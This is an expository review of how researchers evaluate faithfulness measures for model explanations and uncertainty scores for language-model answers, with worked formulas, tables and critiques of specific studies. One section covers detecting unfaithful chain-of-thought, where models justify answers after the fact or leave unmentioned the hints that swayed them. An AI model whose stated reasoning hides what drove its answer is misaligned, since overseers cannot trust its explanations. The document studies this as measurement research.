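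They also tried MEMIT, which changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. The measures' scores under the two editing methods correlated strongly in all three tasks (0.90 to 0.96). But these figures include Counterfactual Edits and Simulatability, which raise the correlations because they score near zero under both methods. Without those two measures, the correlations calculated from the published scores are −0.37 for fact checking, 0.89 for analogies and 0.15 for object counting. The ranking of the remaining measures therefore depended on the editing method in two of the three tasks.

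Another objection is that the explanations in the main experiments are synthetic. Zaman and Srivastava built them to state the edited fact, because the model's own explanations often left it out. This makes it clearer which explanations are right, but it also means the measures are tested on text the model didn't write. When the researchers used the model's own explanations, they again reported correlations of at least 0.90 with the main results. Without the same two measures, the correlations fall to −0.40, 0.84, 0.15 and 0.13 for the four tasks.

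Filler Tokens, for example, scored 0.82 in fact checking, but only 0.46 with MEMIT and 0.48 with the model's own explanations. The general finding that these measures do poorly holds under both changes, but the evidence is too unstable to identify the best one.

### Two measures without an answer key

Researchers often use such measures without testing them on explanations known to be right or wrong. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two of them to explanations that four language models wrote for their own answers. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the explanation was faithful by one measure and unfaithful by the other for 48 per cent of items. This rate ranged from 36 per cent for Mistral-7B to 54 per cent for Llama-70B. Over all six datasets, it was 50 per cent.

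The first measure averages three tests. One is nearly the same as the second measure, which slightly edits the explanation so that it supports a different answer and checks whether the model switches to that answer. The other two check whether questions drawn from the explanation can be answered from it, and whether the model detects that information is missing when the explanation's key words are removed.

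Part of the disagreement comes from turning the first measure's score into a yes or no. Dhaini and colleagues called an explanation faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its dataset and model, which was meant to select roughly the top quarter. But at least 42 per cent of Llama-70B's ECQA explanations passed, presumably because many scores were tied at the cutoff. On average, about 58 more of the 310 items passed the first measure than the second, so the two would have disagreed on about 19 per cent of items even if they had ranked every explanation in the same order.

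That leaves about 30 percentage points that the pass rates don't account for. The choice of measure also affected Mistral-7B's accuracy on maths problems. When Dhaini and colleagues used each measure to pick example explanations for the model's prompts, accuracy fell by 6 points with one measure and by 41 points with the other, compared with picking at random. Nobody knows which explanations were faithful, so we can't tell from the disagreement which measure is wrong.

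### Planted reasons and real ones

A measure could pass every planted test and still fail in ordinary use, because planted reasons are simpler than real ones. When "#0" appears in the input, it is the one decisive reason for the model's answer, but a judgment about a long review may rest on dozens of weak reasons. Sun adds that such answer keys are tied to particular tasks and interventions, so they aren't a general standard of faithfulness.

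Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested this worry in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They gave seven models the correct answers to maths problems and told them to write reasoning that led there, which produced artificial examples of reasoning made up afterwards. Simple detectors that read a model's internal state could distinguish these examples from genuine reasoning in all seven models. But the detectors from two of these models did not perform significantly better than chance on reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful.

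A less artificial set-up did somewhat better. Angdembay and colleagues took problems that a model had got wrong, added a hint at the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. A detector trained on these cases carried over to wrong answers with human labels on Llama, though with an average AUROC of only 0.62, but failed the same test on Qwen.

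Even in tests that use hints, which explanations count as faithful is open to dispute, because the researcher knows that the hint was there but has to decide what a faithful explanation should say about it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that failing to mention a hint is a misleading sign of unfaithfulness.

One common measure did poorly against the human labels. It removes each reasoning step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability, and a larger change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. On 633 pieces of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.35, so it usually scored unfaithful reasoning higher than faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a made-up justification with a missing step no longer supports the answer. They also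 note that Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) found below-chance results for related measures using a constructed answer key.

Human labels can't be assumed correct either, because Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness applies to them. The annotators may have been influenced by whether the answer was right, since 69 per cent of the reasoning they labelled unfaithful led to a wrong answer. The figure was 52 per cent in an earlier version of the labels.

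## Judging uncertainty scores by whether they predict errors

People who rely on a language model's answers need to know which ones to check, so researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by how well it predicts errors. The datasets they use include reference answers, but a model that writes its own answers can word a correct one in many ways, so researchers have to choose a rule for deciding which answers match the reference. The choice of this rule, called the correctness function, can change which score ranks best.

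### Scores for generated text

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The cheapest scores use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Sequence probability multiplies them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $L$ is its number of tokens. A low probability means high uncertainty. Each factor is below 1, so long answers tend to look more uncertain than short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.8 and each word is one token, "Canberra" gets 0.80 and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" gets 0.26. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the tokens:

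$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right)$$

It is 1.25 for both answers. A variant called MARS gives more weight to the tokens that contribute most to the meaning.

Agreement scores come from asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and comparing the answers. Suppose five runs return "Canberra" three times, "It is Canberra" once and "Sydney" once. A second model, usually one trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, sorts these into two meanings. The simplest score, NumSet, is the number of meanings, here 2. Deg is one minus the average similarity $w_{ij}$ over all pairs of the $m$ answers, including each answer paired with itself:

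$$\mathrm{Deg} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

If the similarity is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, 17 of the 25 pairs match and Deg is 0.32. EigV is a smoother count of the meanings, and Ecc (eccentricity) measures how far the answers lie from their common centre. These scores need only the text of the answers, so they work on models available only through an API.

Hybrid scores combine agreement with token probabilities. Semantic entropy is the best known. Suppose the three different texts have sequence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Scaled to add up to 1, these probabilities have an ordinary entropy of 1.30 bits. Semantic entropy first adds together the probabilities of the two texts that mean Canberra, which lowers the entropy to 0.54 bits. More of the uncertainty was therefore about how to word the answer than about which city to name.

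Another approach is to prompt the model to assess its own answer. A verbalized probability is the model's confidence in its answer, written as a number. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when prompted to judge whether its answer is true or false. BSDetector combines self-assessment with agreement among sampled answers. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is right.

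An agreement score can fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths question on which a small model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result. Conversely, if a user asks for any city in Australia, a model might answer Sydney, Perth and Hobart in three runs, all correct. High uncertainty would accurately describe the spread of answers, but would count against the score in a test of error prediction. Such tests therefore measure how useful a score is for finding mistakes, which isn't quite the same as how well it measures uncertainty.

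### Ranking and calibration

With $u_i$ as the uncertainty score of answer $i$, AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(u_i < u_j \mid \text{answer } i \text{ is right, answer } j \text{ is wrong})$$

Suppose a model answers five questions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, where high confidence means low uncertainty. The third and fifth answers are wrong. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

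The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) describes what happens when a user discards the most uncertain answers first. Let $A$ be the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the user discards none, one, two and so on. Then

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

In the example, $A$ is 0.80 with these confidences, 0.60 with random rejection and 0.87 with perfect rejection, which gives a PRR of 0.75. PRR also works when outputs are graded by quality instead of marked right or wrong. This suits LM-Polygraph, a software library and benchmark that Fadeeva and colleagues released in 2023, because it covers summarization and translation as well as question answering.

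Neither measure depends on whether a confidence of 0.9 means that the answer is right 90 per cent of the time. Calibration error tests this by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error, and $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and ranking. Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score.

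The table shows how much the measures can differ on the same five answers. ECE is calculated here with two groups of answers, one with confidence above 0.5 and one with confidence below it.

| Confidences | AUROC | PRR | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| The same, halved | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

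Halving a model's well-calibrated confidence scores doesn't change how they rank its answers, but the scores are no longer calibrated. If a model is right 60% of the time, giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

### Twenty-one methods on five models

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 21 methods on two Qwen3 models (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), two Llama 3.2 models (1 and 3 billion) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), school maths problems (GSM8K) and 164 programming problems (HumanEval). The four small models answered once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. Sixteen methods were tested in both settings, and the other five were designed for reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 only answered directly and was tested with seven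 methods.

When Qwen3-1.7B answers trivia questions directly, how well an uncertainty score performs depends heavily on the measure. All figures are percentages. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, AUARC is the average accuracy as a user rejects more answers, and MCE is the largest calibration gap in any group. Higher is better for the first three measures and lower is better for the last three.

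| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | AUARC | ECE | MCE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSDetector | 72.3 | 29.0 | 26.1 | 57.4 | 66.0 | 48.0 |
| MARS | 71.7 | 35.6 | 30.1 | 65.9 | 72.2 | 58.3 |
| Perplexity | 71.0 | 35.1 | 29.8 | 73.9 | 79.5 | 69.4 |
| Deg | 69.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 | 50.3 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| Sequence probability | 67.6 | 29.9 | 22.5 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 36.9 |
| P(True) | 65.0 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 50.7 | 56.2 | 40.8 |
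| Verbalized probability | 57.7 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 58.9 |
| Ecc | 36.6 | 17.8 | 11.3 | 40.6 | 76.4 | 33.2 |

Five of the sixteen scores come first on at least one measure. Ecc has the worst AUROC but the best calibration error and Brier score. Perplexity does better than sequence probability on all three ranking measures but worse on all three calibration measures. Some leads are tiny, such as BSDetector's 0.6-point lead over MARS on AUROC, which is no larger than the published margins of error.

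All sixteen methods have worse Brier scores than the 25 that would come from giving every answer a confidence of 50 per cent. The model probably got only about a fifth of the questions right, and the methods' confidences were far too high. Ecc may have had the best calibration simply because its confidences were lower on average. Many of these scores also aren't probabilities. A count of meanings such as NumSet has to be converted to a scale from 0 to 1 before anyone can calculate its calibration error, and the result depends on the conversion.

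The Ecc result may also be due to a mistake. Its AUROC is below 50 in 23 of the 27 combinations of model, task and setting, and sometimes as low as 19. An uninformative score would stay near 50, so Ecc does contain information, and reversing its sign would turn 19 into 81. Most likely, the sign was reversed somewhere in the calculation, so that high values meant low uncertainty instead of high. If so, Ecc is a bad example of a trade-off between ranking and calibration, although perplexity and sequence probability still show one.

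The seventh measure that Ou and colleagues use, the area under the risk-coverage curve, adds almost no information beyond AUARC, although they describe it as a separate test of coverage. In their tables, the two always add up to between 99.4 and 100, and the total is nearly the same for every method on a given task and model. The overall ranking averages all seven measures, so it counts nearly the same quantity twice.

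### Cells with almost no right answers

Qwen3-1.7B probably got only 2 or 3 per cent of the maths problems right when it answered directly. This estimate comes from the AUPRC, which for a random score is about equal to the model's accuracy. For 14 of the 16 methods, it was between 1.9 and 3.5 per cent. On GSM8K's standard test set of 1,319 problems, that would be around 30 right answers, and every AUROC in this part of the table depends on how those few answers rank against the rest. Most of the published margins are between 3 and 5 points.

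The other two methods, verbalized probability and P(True), have AUPRCs of 18 and 14 per cent. P(True) has an AUROC of only 37 per cent, which means it ranked right answers below wrong ones more often than not. Such a method is unlikely to have an AUPRC several times the model's accuracy, as P(True) does here. The two methods were probably tested on a different set of answers, more of which were right. If so, their scores can't be compared directly with the others in the table.

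The ECE of 42.6 per cent and the Brier score of 2.9 per cent given for Ecc on these problems can't both be correct. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, which here is $0.426^2 = 0.18$, or 18 per cent.

When the same model wrote out its reasoning, it got most of the problems right, and Deg's AUROC rose from 46 to 88 even though Deg itself had not changed. When nearly all answers are wrong, a user can learn little about any uncertainty score by measuring how well it predicts errors, and would learn more from the accuracy alone.

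### The overall winners

Across the four small models and all measures, Deg and EigV had the best average ranks in both settings. The two scores are almost the same, with AUROCs that never differ by more than 0.4 points. Their lead depends on the model. On trivia questions answered directly by the larger Llama model, Deg had an AUROC of 84 and perplexity had 61. On the same questions with Qwen3-4B, Deg had 76, behind P(True) with 86 and sequence probability with 85.

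Sequence probability ranked just below Deg and EigV for direct answers but fell ten places when the models wrote out their reasoning. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning varies in length and wording, which adds noise to scores based on token probabilities. Semantic entropy rose six places. The five methods designed for reasoning ranked near the bottom.

Average ranks are therefore a sensible starting point but a poor basis for choosing a score for a particular model. The comparison also proposes a new classification of the sources of uncertainty and reports that larger models had lower uncertainty, but neither helps decide which score best predicts errors.

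### Marking the answers

In describing their experiments, Ou and colleagues mention unit tests for the programming problems but no rule for marking the trivia answers. Such omissions are common. Liang and colleagues observe that researchers use different rules for marking answers, often without stating them, and then compare the results as if they measured the same thing.

Older correctness functions count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The usual version, F1, combines the two:

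$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Computing AUROC requires labeling each answer right or wrong, so researchers choose a cutoff for the answer's score against the reference. Published studies have used cutoffs from 0.1 to 1. The table shows the scores of four answers when the reference is "Canberra".

| Answer | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall |
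|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.00 | 1 |
| Canberra, Sydney or Perth | 0.40 | 1 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.29 | 1 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0 |

With a common cutoff of 0.5, F1 marks the full sentence as wrong. No F1 cutoff can accept the full sentence and reject the list of three cities, because the list scores higher. Recall accepts both, so a model could pass by naming several cities each time.

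Embedding-based functions compare the texts' vectors instead of their words, but they also need a cutoff. Judging models avoid the need for a cutoff more easily. One kind is a large language model that is given the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer right or wrong. Another is AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

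Every correctness function makes mistakes, and some kinds do more damage than others. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for what happens when each label has the same chance $p$ of being wrong, regardless of the answer:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \mathrm{AUROC}\,(1 - 2p) + p$$

If 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.75 becomes 0.70. Both move towards 0.5 and the gap between them shrinks, but on a large enough dataset, random mistakes can't reverse their order as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

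The formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. If the model is right just 10 per cent of the time, the same labelling error rate lowers the two AUROCs much further, to about 0.65 and 0.62, because half of the answers labelled right are wrong. Their order stays the same, but a researcher would need many more questions to detect it.

The ranking of uncertainty scores can reverse when labeling mistakes share a cause with one of the scores. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long. Length is then unrelated to whether an answer is right. Now suppose the correctness function marks every long answer wrong, as ROUGE-L F1 tends to do when the reference is a single word. A quarter of the labels are now wrong, all on long answers that are right.

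| Score | Correct labels | A quarter wrong at random | Long answers all marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good score unrelated to length | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Answer length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

When labeling mistakes depend on answer length, length goes from a useless uncertainty score to one that appears clearly better than the good score. Random mistakes at the same rate don't change the ranking, so the number of mistakes matters less than whether a score predicts them. Sequence probability is vulnerable because it falls as answers get longer. It assigns low confidence to "The capital of Australia is Canberra", ROUGE-L marks the sentence wrong, and the score's AUROC rises as if it had found an error.

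### Length alone as a rival

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested whether this happens in practice. They ran 8 uncertainty methods with 4 models on 4 question-answering datasets and judged the same answers using 7 correctness functions. The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness function, and sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes moved the most in the ranking.

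Four people checked each of 450 answers to find out which functions to trust. The two kinds of judging model agreed best with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall when it required every word of the reference. Most of the word-overlap and embedding functions used in earlier studies did poorly. Some agreed with people no more than chance would, because a badly chosen cutoff gave nearly all answers the same label. The best cutoff varied across datasets and depended heavily on how wordy the model was, so researchers can't solve the problem with a single value.

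Santilli and colleagues also found that several uncertainty scores correlated with answer length, some positively and some negatively, and that ROUGE-L F1 favoured short answers even among those that all four people had marked the same way. They then used length itself as an uncertainty score. It performed about as well as real methods when word-overlap or embedding functions graded the answers, but came last when models judged them. Word-overlap and embedding functions are therefore a poor guide to which uncertainty method to use.

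They suspect that the same effect inflated the ranking of sequence probability in LM-Polygraph's 2023 results, which used word overlap and embeddings. A 2025 version of the benchmark uses AlignScore.

A probe trained on answers labelled by a correctness function can also learn that function's mistakes. If researchers then test the probe with the same function, reproducing those mistakes raises the probe's score. Santilli and colleagues trained one version of their probe on labels from a judging model and another on labels from ROUGE-L recall, and they state which version produced each result. Other studies that include probes should do the same.

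### Choosing a rule to favour a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could gain by deliberately choosing a favorable correctness function. For each of 14 scores, they counted how often it ranked among the top three on question-answering tasks, once with results averaged over several judging models and once with the function and settings that favored that score most.

| Score | Averaged judges | Most favourable function |
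|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 38% | 69% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| TokenSAR (tokens weighted by relevance) | 6% | 6% |
| Predictive entropy | 0% | 19% |

If all 14 scores were equally good, each would be in the top three 21 per cent of the time. A researcher could make the lowest token probability look like one of the best scores by choosing the right correctness function, even though it is below average according to the judges. Some increase is inevitable when picking the best of many noisy results. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has done this deliberately, but a researcher who tries several correctness functions and reports the one with the clearest results could get the same effect without meaning to.

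The table also complicates the case against answer length. Under averaged judges, length made the top three in 31 per cent of cases, which is better than average, whereas Santilli and colleagues found that it came last under judging models. The two studies used different models, datasets and competing methods, any of which could explain the difference. Length may also be a sign of error for some models. Ielanskyi and colleagues included it because they expected a model that doesn't know the answer to write longer text with less content. A correlation between an uncertainty score and length is therefore not proof of bias, but it becomes a problem when the correctness function penalises long answers regardless of whether they are correct.

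This affects the choice between sequence probability and perplexity. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that correcting for length did harm in nearly all their tests, which would favour sequence probability. An exception in their results is semantic entropy, which was in the top three on question answering in 56 per cent of cases with the correction and 13 per cent without it.

### Averaging over several judges

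A judging model's labels can change if researchers run it again, reword its instructions or replace it with another model. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judges with different instructions, calculating a separate AUROC from each judge's labels, and averaging the results:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{AUROC}_k$$

Averaging the AUROCs calculated for each judge keeps the judges' disagreements in the calculation, unlike taking a majority vote on each answer and calculating one AUROC. It also lets researchers see how much the result varies with the judge.

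With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC was as high as 0.04, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.08. Many published differences between methods are smaller than that. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, as expected if their errors were mostly independent, and using more than about ten helped little further.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges make. If every judge scores confidently worded answers too highly, for instance, the average will also be too high, and the small spread between judges will make it look more reliable than it is. Santilli and colleagues raise a similar concern about stated confidence, because an answer's style or vocabulary could influence both the judge and the confidence the model states. They also warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method. If a model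 wrongly accepts "Sydney" in both roles, its confidence will appear justified.

Judging models also require much more computation than a word count, and using several judges multiplies it. The human checks by Santilli and colleagues covered only questions with a single short answer, so they don't show that the same judges would work on summaries or long reports, where people often disagree about what counts as correct. Santilli and colleagues advise checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

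### Tasks with exact marking

Some tasks don't need a judge because a program can check the answer. Researchers can run generated code against unit tests, or check whether a text meets a stated requirement, such as a fixed number of words. Ielanskyi and colleagues used writing tasks of the second kind to test the judges themselves. Most judges ranked the uncertainty methods very differently than the exact check did. Only the largest judges, with instructions rewritten for the task, produced a similar ranking. The judges had compared each text with a reference text, although two texts can both meet the requirement and otherwise have nothing in common.

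Even when answers are marked exactly, the rankings differ across tasks. Ielanskyi and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess, to combine their results and found that no method was best everywhere. Simple scores often did well outside question answering. In the comparison by Ou and colleagues, Deg had an AUROC of 76 on trivia with Qwen3-4B but only 48 on programming problems, where unit tests decided which answers were right. Marking errors probably don't explain a drop that large. The cause may be the model that groups answers by meaning. Researchers usually train it on ordinary sentences, so it may not recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing.

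## Is added noise a fair stand-in for what a model does not know?

Researchers can test an uncertainty score without grading any answers, by damaging the input and checking whether uncertainty rises. Marjanović and colleagues did this in the 2024 study, using noise they did not expect to be in the models' training data. They treated this noise as a simulation of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce. Whether the noise simulates this kind of uncertainty depends on how it changes the text.

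### Measuring doubt against damage

Adding noise gives researchers more control than using naturally difficult texts. They know which words changed, can raise the noise level in steps, and can compare each text with its own clean version, so differences in topic or difficulty between texts don't affect the result.

Ielanskyi and colleagues turn this into a test called perturbation detection. It rests on the requirement that a sound uncertainty score should not be lower for a damaged input than for the original. For each text, they correlate the score $u$ with the noise level $\alpha$, and then average over the $N$ texts:

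$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Cor}\left[u\big(x_i^{(\alpha)}\big),\ \alpha\right]$$

Here $x_i^{(\alpha)}$ is text $i$ with a share $\alpha$ of its words altered. If the score for one text is 0.2 without noise, 0.5 at 30 per cent and 0.4 at 60 per cent, the rank correlation between noise level and score is 0.5. Ielanskyi and colleagues applied the test to two question-answering datasets by shuffling the words of the passage each question was about.

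Ielanskyi and colleagues' results on this test differed from those on their other tests. Correcting for answer length helped perplexity and semantic entropy, and answer length alone was a very strong score. A score may therefore do well without measuring doubt, because shuffled passages change answer length. They leave it to future work to find the cause and to check whether the test favours certain scores for certain kinds of noise.

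A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much the score rises. If accuracy falls from 90 to 60 to 30 per cent while the score rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 to 0.12, the correlation is still 1. Nor does a rise distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because Ielanskyi and colleagues apply the same requirement to both.

The noise level is only a rough measure of the damage. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 30 per cent of the tokens in encyclopedia text and measured GPT-2's loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. The loss was 3.9 on clean text and 8.5 after random replacements. It rose to 11.0 when the replacements at the same positions were chosen by HotFlip, the gradient-based method used for the gradient order in the 2024 study. HotFlip did more damage than random replacement in all six models they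 tested.

### What noise does to the right answer

Replacing a word with a synonym can change the correct answer, as when "disingenuous" replaces "artful". If a model then gives negative a probability of 0.95, its correct reading counts as a confident error. Shuffling words can also change the answer. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words but give different answers to "Who ran away?"

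The same noise level can produce very different mixtures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If masking removes both adjectives from "A superb, moving film", the text no longer determines the label, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. At a noise level of 50 per cent, two of the four words change, and one of the six possible pairs is the two adjectives. If either adjective is enough to settle the label, masking words in random order leaves a perfectly informed reader with 1 bit of uncertainty in one case out of six, or 0.17 bits on average. Masking in the human order removes both adjectives every time and leaves 1 bit. L33t speak leaves close to zero for anyone who can read "5up3rb".

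Noise can also resemble something in the training data. People sometimes disguise insults by replacing letters with digits, so a model trained on social media posts may have already seen l33t speak, and may even use it to predict the label. Its uncertainty would then be less likely to rise.

Masking words is a reasonable test of total uncertainty, which should be high whenever the answer can't be determined, whatever the cause. It is a poor test of epistemic uncertainty, because no amount of training could recover the missing words.

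### Uncertainty in the 2024 study

Accuracy usually fell much faster than uncertainty rose. On the film reviews, l33t speak sharply lowered BERT's accuracy but raised neither of its uncertainty scores by much. The gap was clearest for RoBERTa, whose accuracy on the reviews fell about as much as the other models' while its uncertainty rose only slightly. GPT-2 was much less certain than the others throughout.

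Marjanović and colleagues compare curves with different units, so interpreting them requires an estimate of how much entropy should rise as accuracy falls. If a classifier with two labels had a confidence on every text equal to its accuracy, its entropy would rise from 0.40 bits at 92 per cent accuracy to 0.97 bits at 60 per cent. A nearly flat entropy curve is therefore a sign of overconfidence. For synonyms, some of the apparent overconfidence may come from labels that no longer fit the text. Masks and l33t speak don't turn praise into criticism, so that explanation doesn't work for them. Calibration error would directly measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the study doesn't report it.

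The predictive and epistemic scores followed similar patterns, and Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence comes from training. But both scores appear to be total entropies, so they would tend to move together anyway. Researchers would need to measure the disagreement between dropout runs to find out how much of the rise was epistemic.

On the hate-speech data, adding l33t speak, unknown-word tokens or masks as noise made BERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and OPT more certain, even though l33t speak greatly reduced accuracy. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from disguised insults in the training posts. When they read the posts, they found such spellings in the two abusive classes but not in the neutral one, where digits appeared in terms like "WW2".

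The paper's own checks give this explanation little support. Words that mix letters and digits made up 0.98 per cent of the neutral class and 0.70 and 0.91 per cent of the other two, and the difference was not significant. The l33t words did not receive higher attributions either. The explanation also fits masking poorly, because nobody types mask tokens in a post. Perhaps the models fall back on one label when they recognise little of the text. Counting the labels they gave to heavily damaged posts would test this.

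Marjanović and colleagues report that Feng and colleagues (2018) and Gupta and colleagues (2021) saw models become more confident on heavily altered text, even after corrections for calibration. In their own 2024 study, they usually did not see this. They point out that the two earlier studies altered words and sentence structure, but they also replaced whole words in their own study, so this can explain only part of the difference in results.

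They also cite both studies for the finding that a model's accuracy can stay the same after changes that make a text harder for people. If a model still gives a scrambled sentence its original label, its high confidence is justified when judged against that label. A person might say the sentence no longer means anything, so the model should be unsure. Without agreement on the right answer for scrambled text, it's hard to say how much of this confidence is excessive.

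### Typing errors inside newer models

Typing errors avoid most of these problems, because a reader can usually tell what the writer meant. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added them to four sets of questions on reading, common sense and school maths. The table shows average accuracy with 10 per cent of the words altered.

| Model | Clean | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters |
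|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

Filler words such as "um" made the questions longer but did little harm. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between filler words and misspellings to the way models split text into tokens. A misspelling breaks a familiar word into unusual pieces, which then receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention.

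To separate the two effects, they copied parts of a model's processing of the clean text into its processing of the damaged text for 100 maths problems. Restoring only the attention pattern significantly lowered accuracy in three of the four open models. On Llama, restoring only the word vectors recovered 56 per cent of the lost accuracy, and restoring both recovered 71 per cent, though the margins of error were wide. The models evidently had trouble with words that a person can still read. More training on misspellings might reduce that trouble, so typing errors are a better stand-in for epistemic uncertainty than masks.

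Maths problems are a possible exception. Swapped letters did 7 to 14 points more damage there than keyboard slips in all four open models, whereas on the other three sets of questions the two never differed by more than 5 points. If the swaps also affected numbers, "48" could become "84", leaving the problem readable but changing its answer. Zhu and colleagues find that damaged numbers dominate the failures on maths problems. They attribute this to the difficulty of recovering a number from the rest of the text, which could also be true.

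Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and attention but not uncertainty, so their results don't show whether the models' uncertainty rose as they made more errors. The losses Chan, Liu and colleagues measured on GPT-2 show how a score can fall as damage increases. The percentages in the table are shares of characters in the first two rows, words in the synonym row and tokens in the last row.

| Noise | 0% | 5% | 30% | 50% |
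|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 3.92 | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard slips | 3.92 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Synonyms | 3.92 | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Random tokens | 3.92 | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |

GPT-2 predicted each token better when half the characters were damaged than when 30 per cent were. This is probably because badly damaged text splits into tokens of one or two characters, and there are far fewer of these than whole words. A uniform guess among 80 characters has a loss of only $\ln 80 \approx 4.4$. The loss here is for predicting the damaged text, not the answer to a question, but any score averaged over tokens could mislead in the same way when the noise changes how the text splits into tokens.

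### Matched questions instead of noise

Instead of damaging a text, researchers can write versions of a question whose source of uncertainty they know. Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions. A set in this style might look like this:

| Question | Source of uncertainty | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is the capital of Australia? | Missing knowledge | Canberra |
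| Name a city in Australia. | Missing knowledge and several valid answers | Any Australian city |
| Which city is the capital of that Australian state? | Ambiguous question | Ask which state |

They started with 592 questions that had several correct answers. GPT-5 rewrote each one in the three forms, and graduate students accepted, edited or rejected every result. If the students rejected one version, the whole set was dropped. For the single-answer questions, the students also checked the facts with a web search. The ambiguous questions were the hardest to produce, and 218 needed editing, because GPT-5 tended to remove too much or too little context.

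Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 uncertainty scores on answers from five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They compared the scores by PRR, which measures how much answer quality improves when a user rejects the most uncertain answers. The table gives the average PRR across the five models for seven of the scores. Semantic Density, which did best on single-answer questions, measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the model's main answer.

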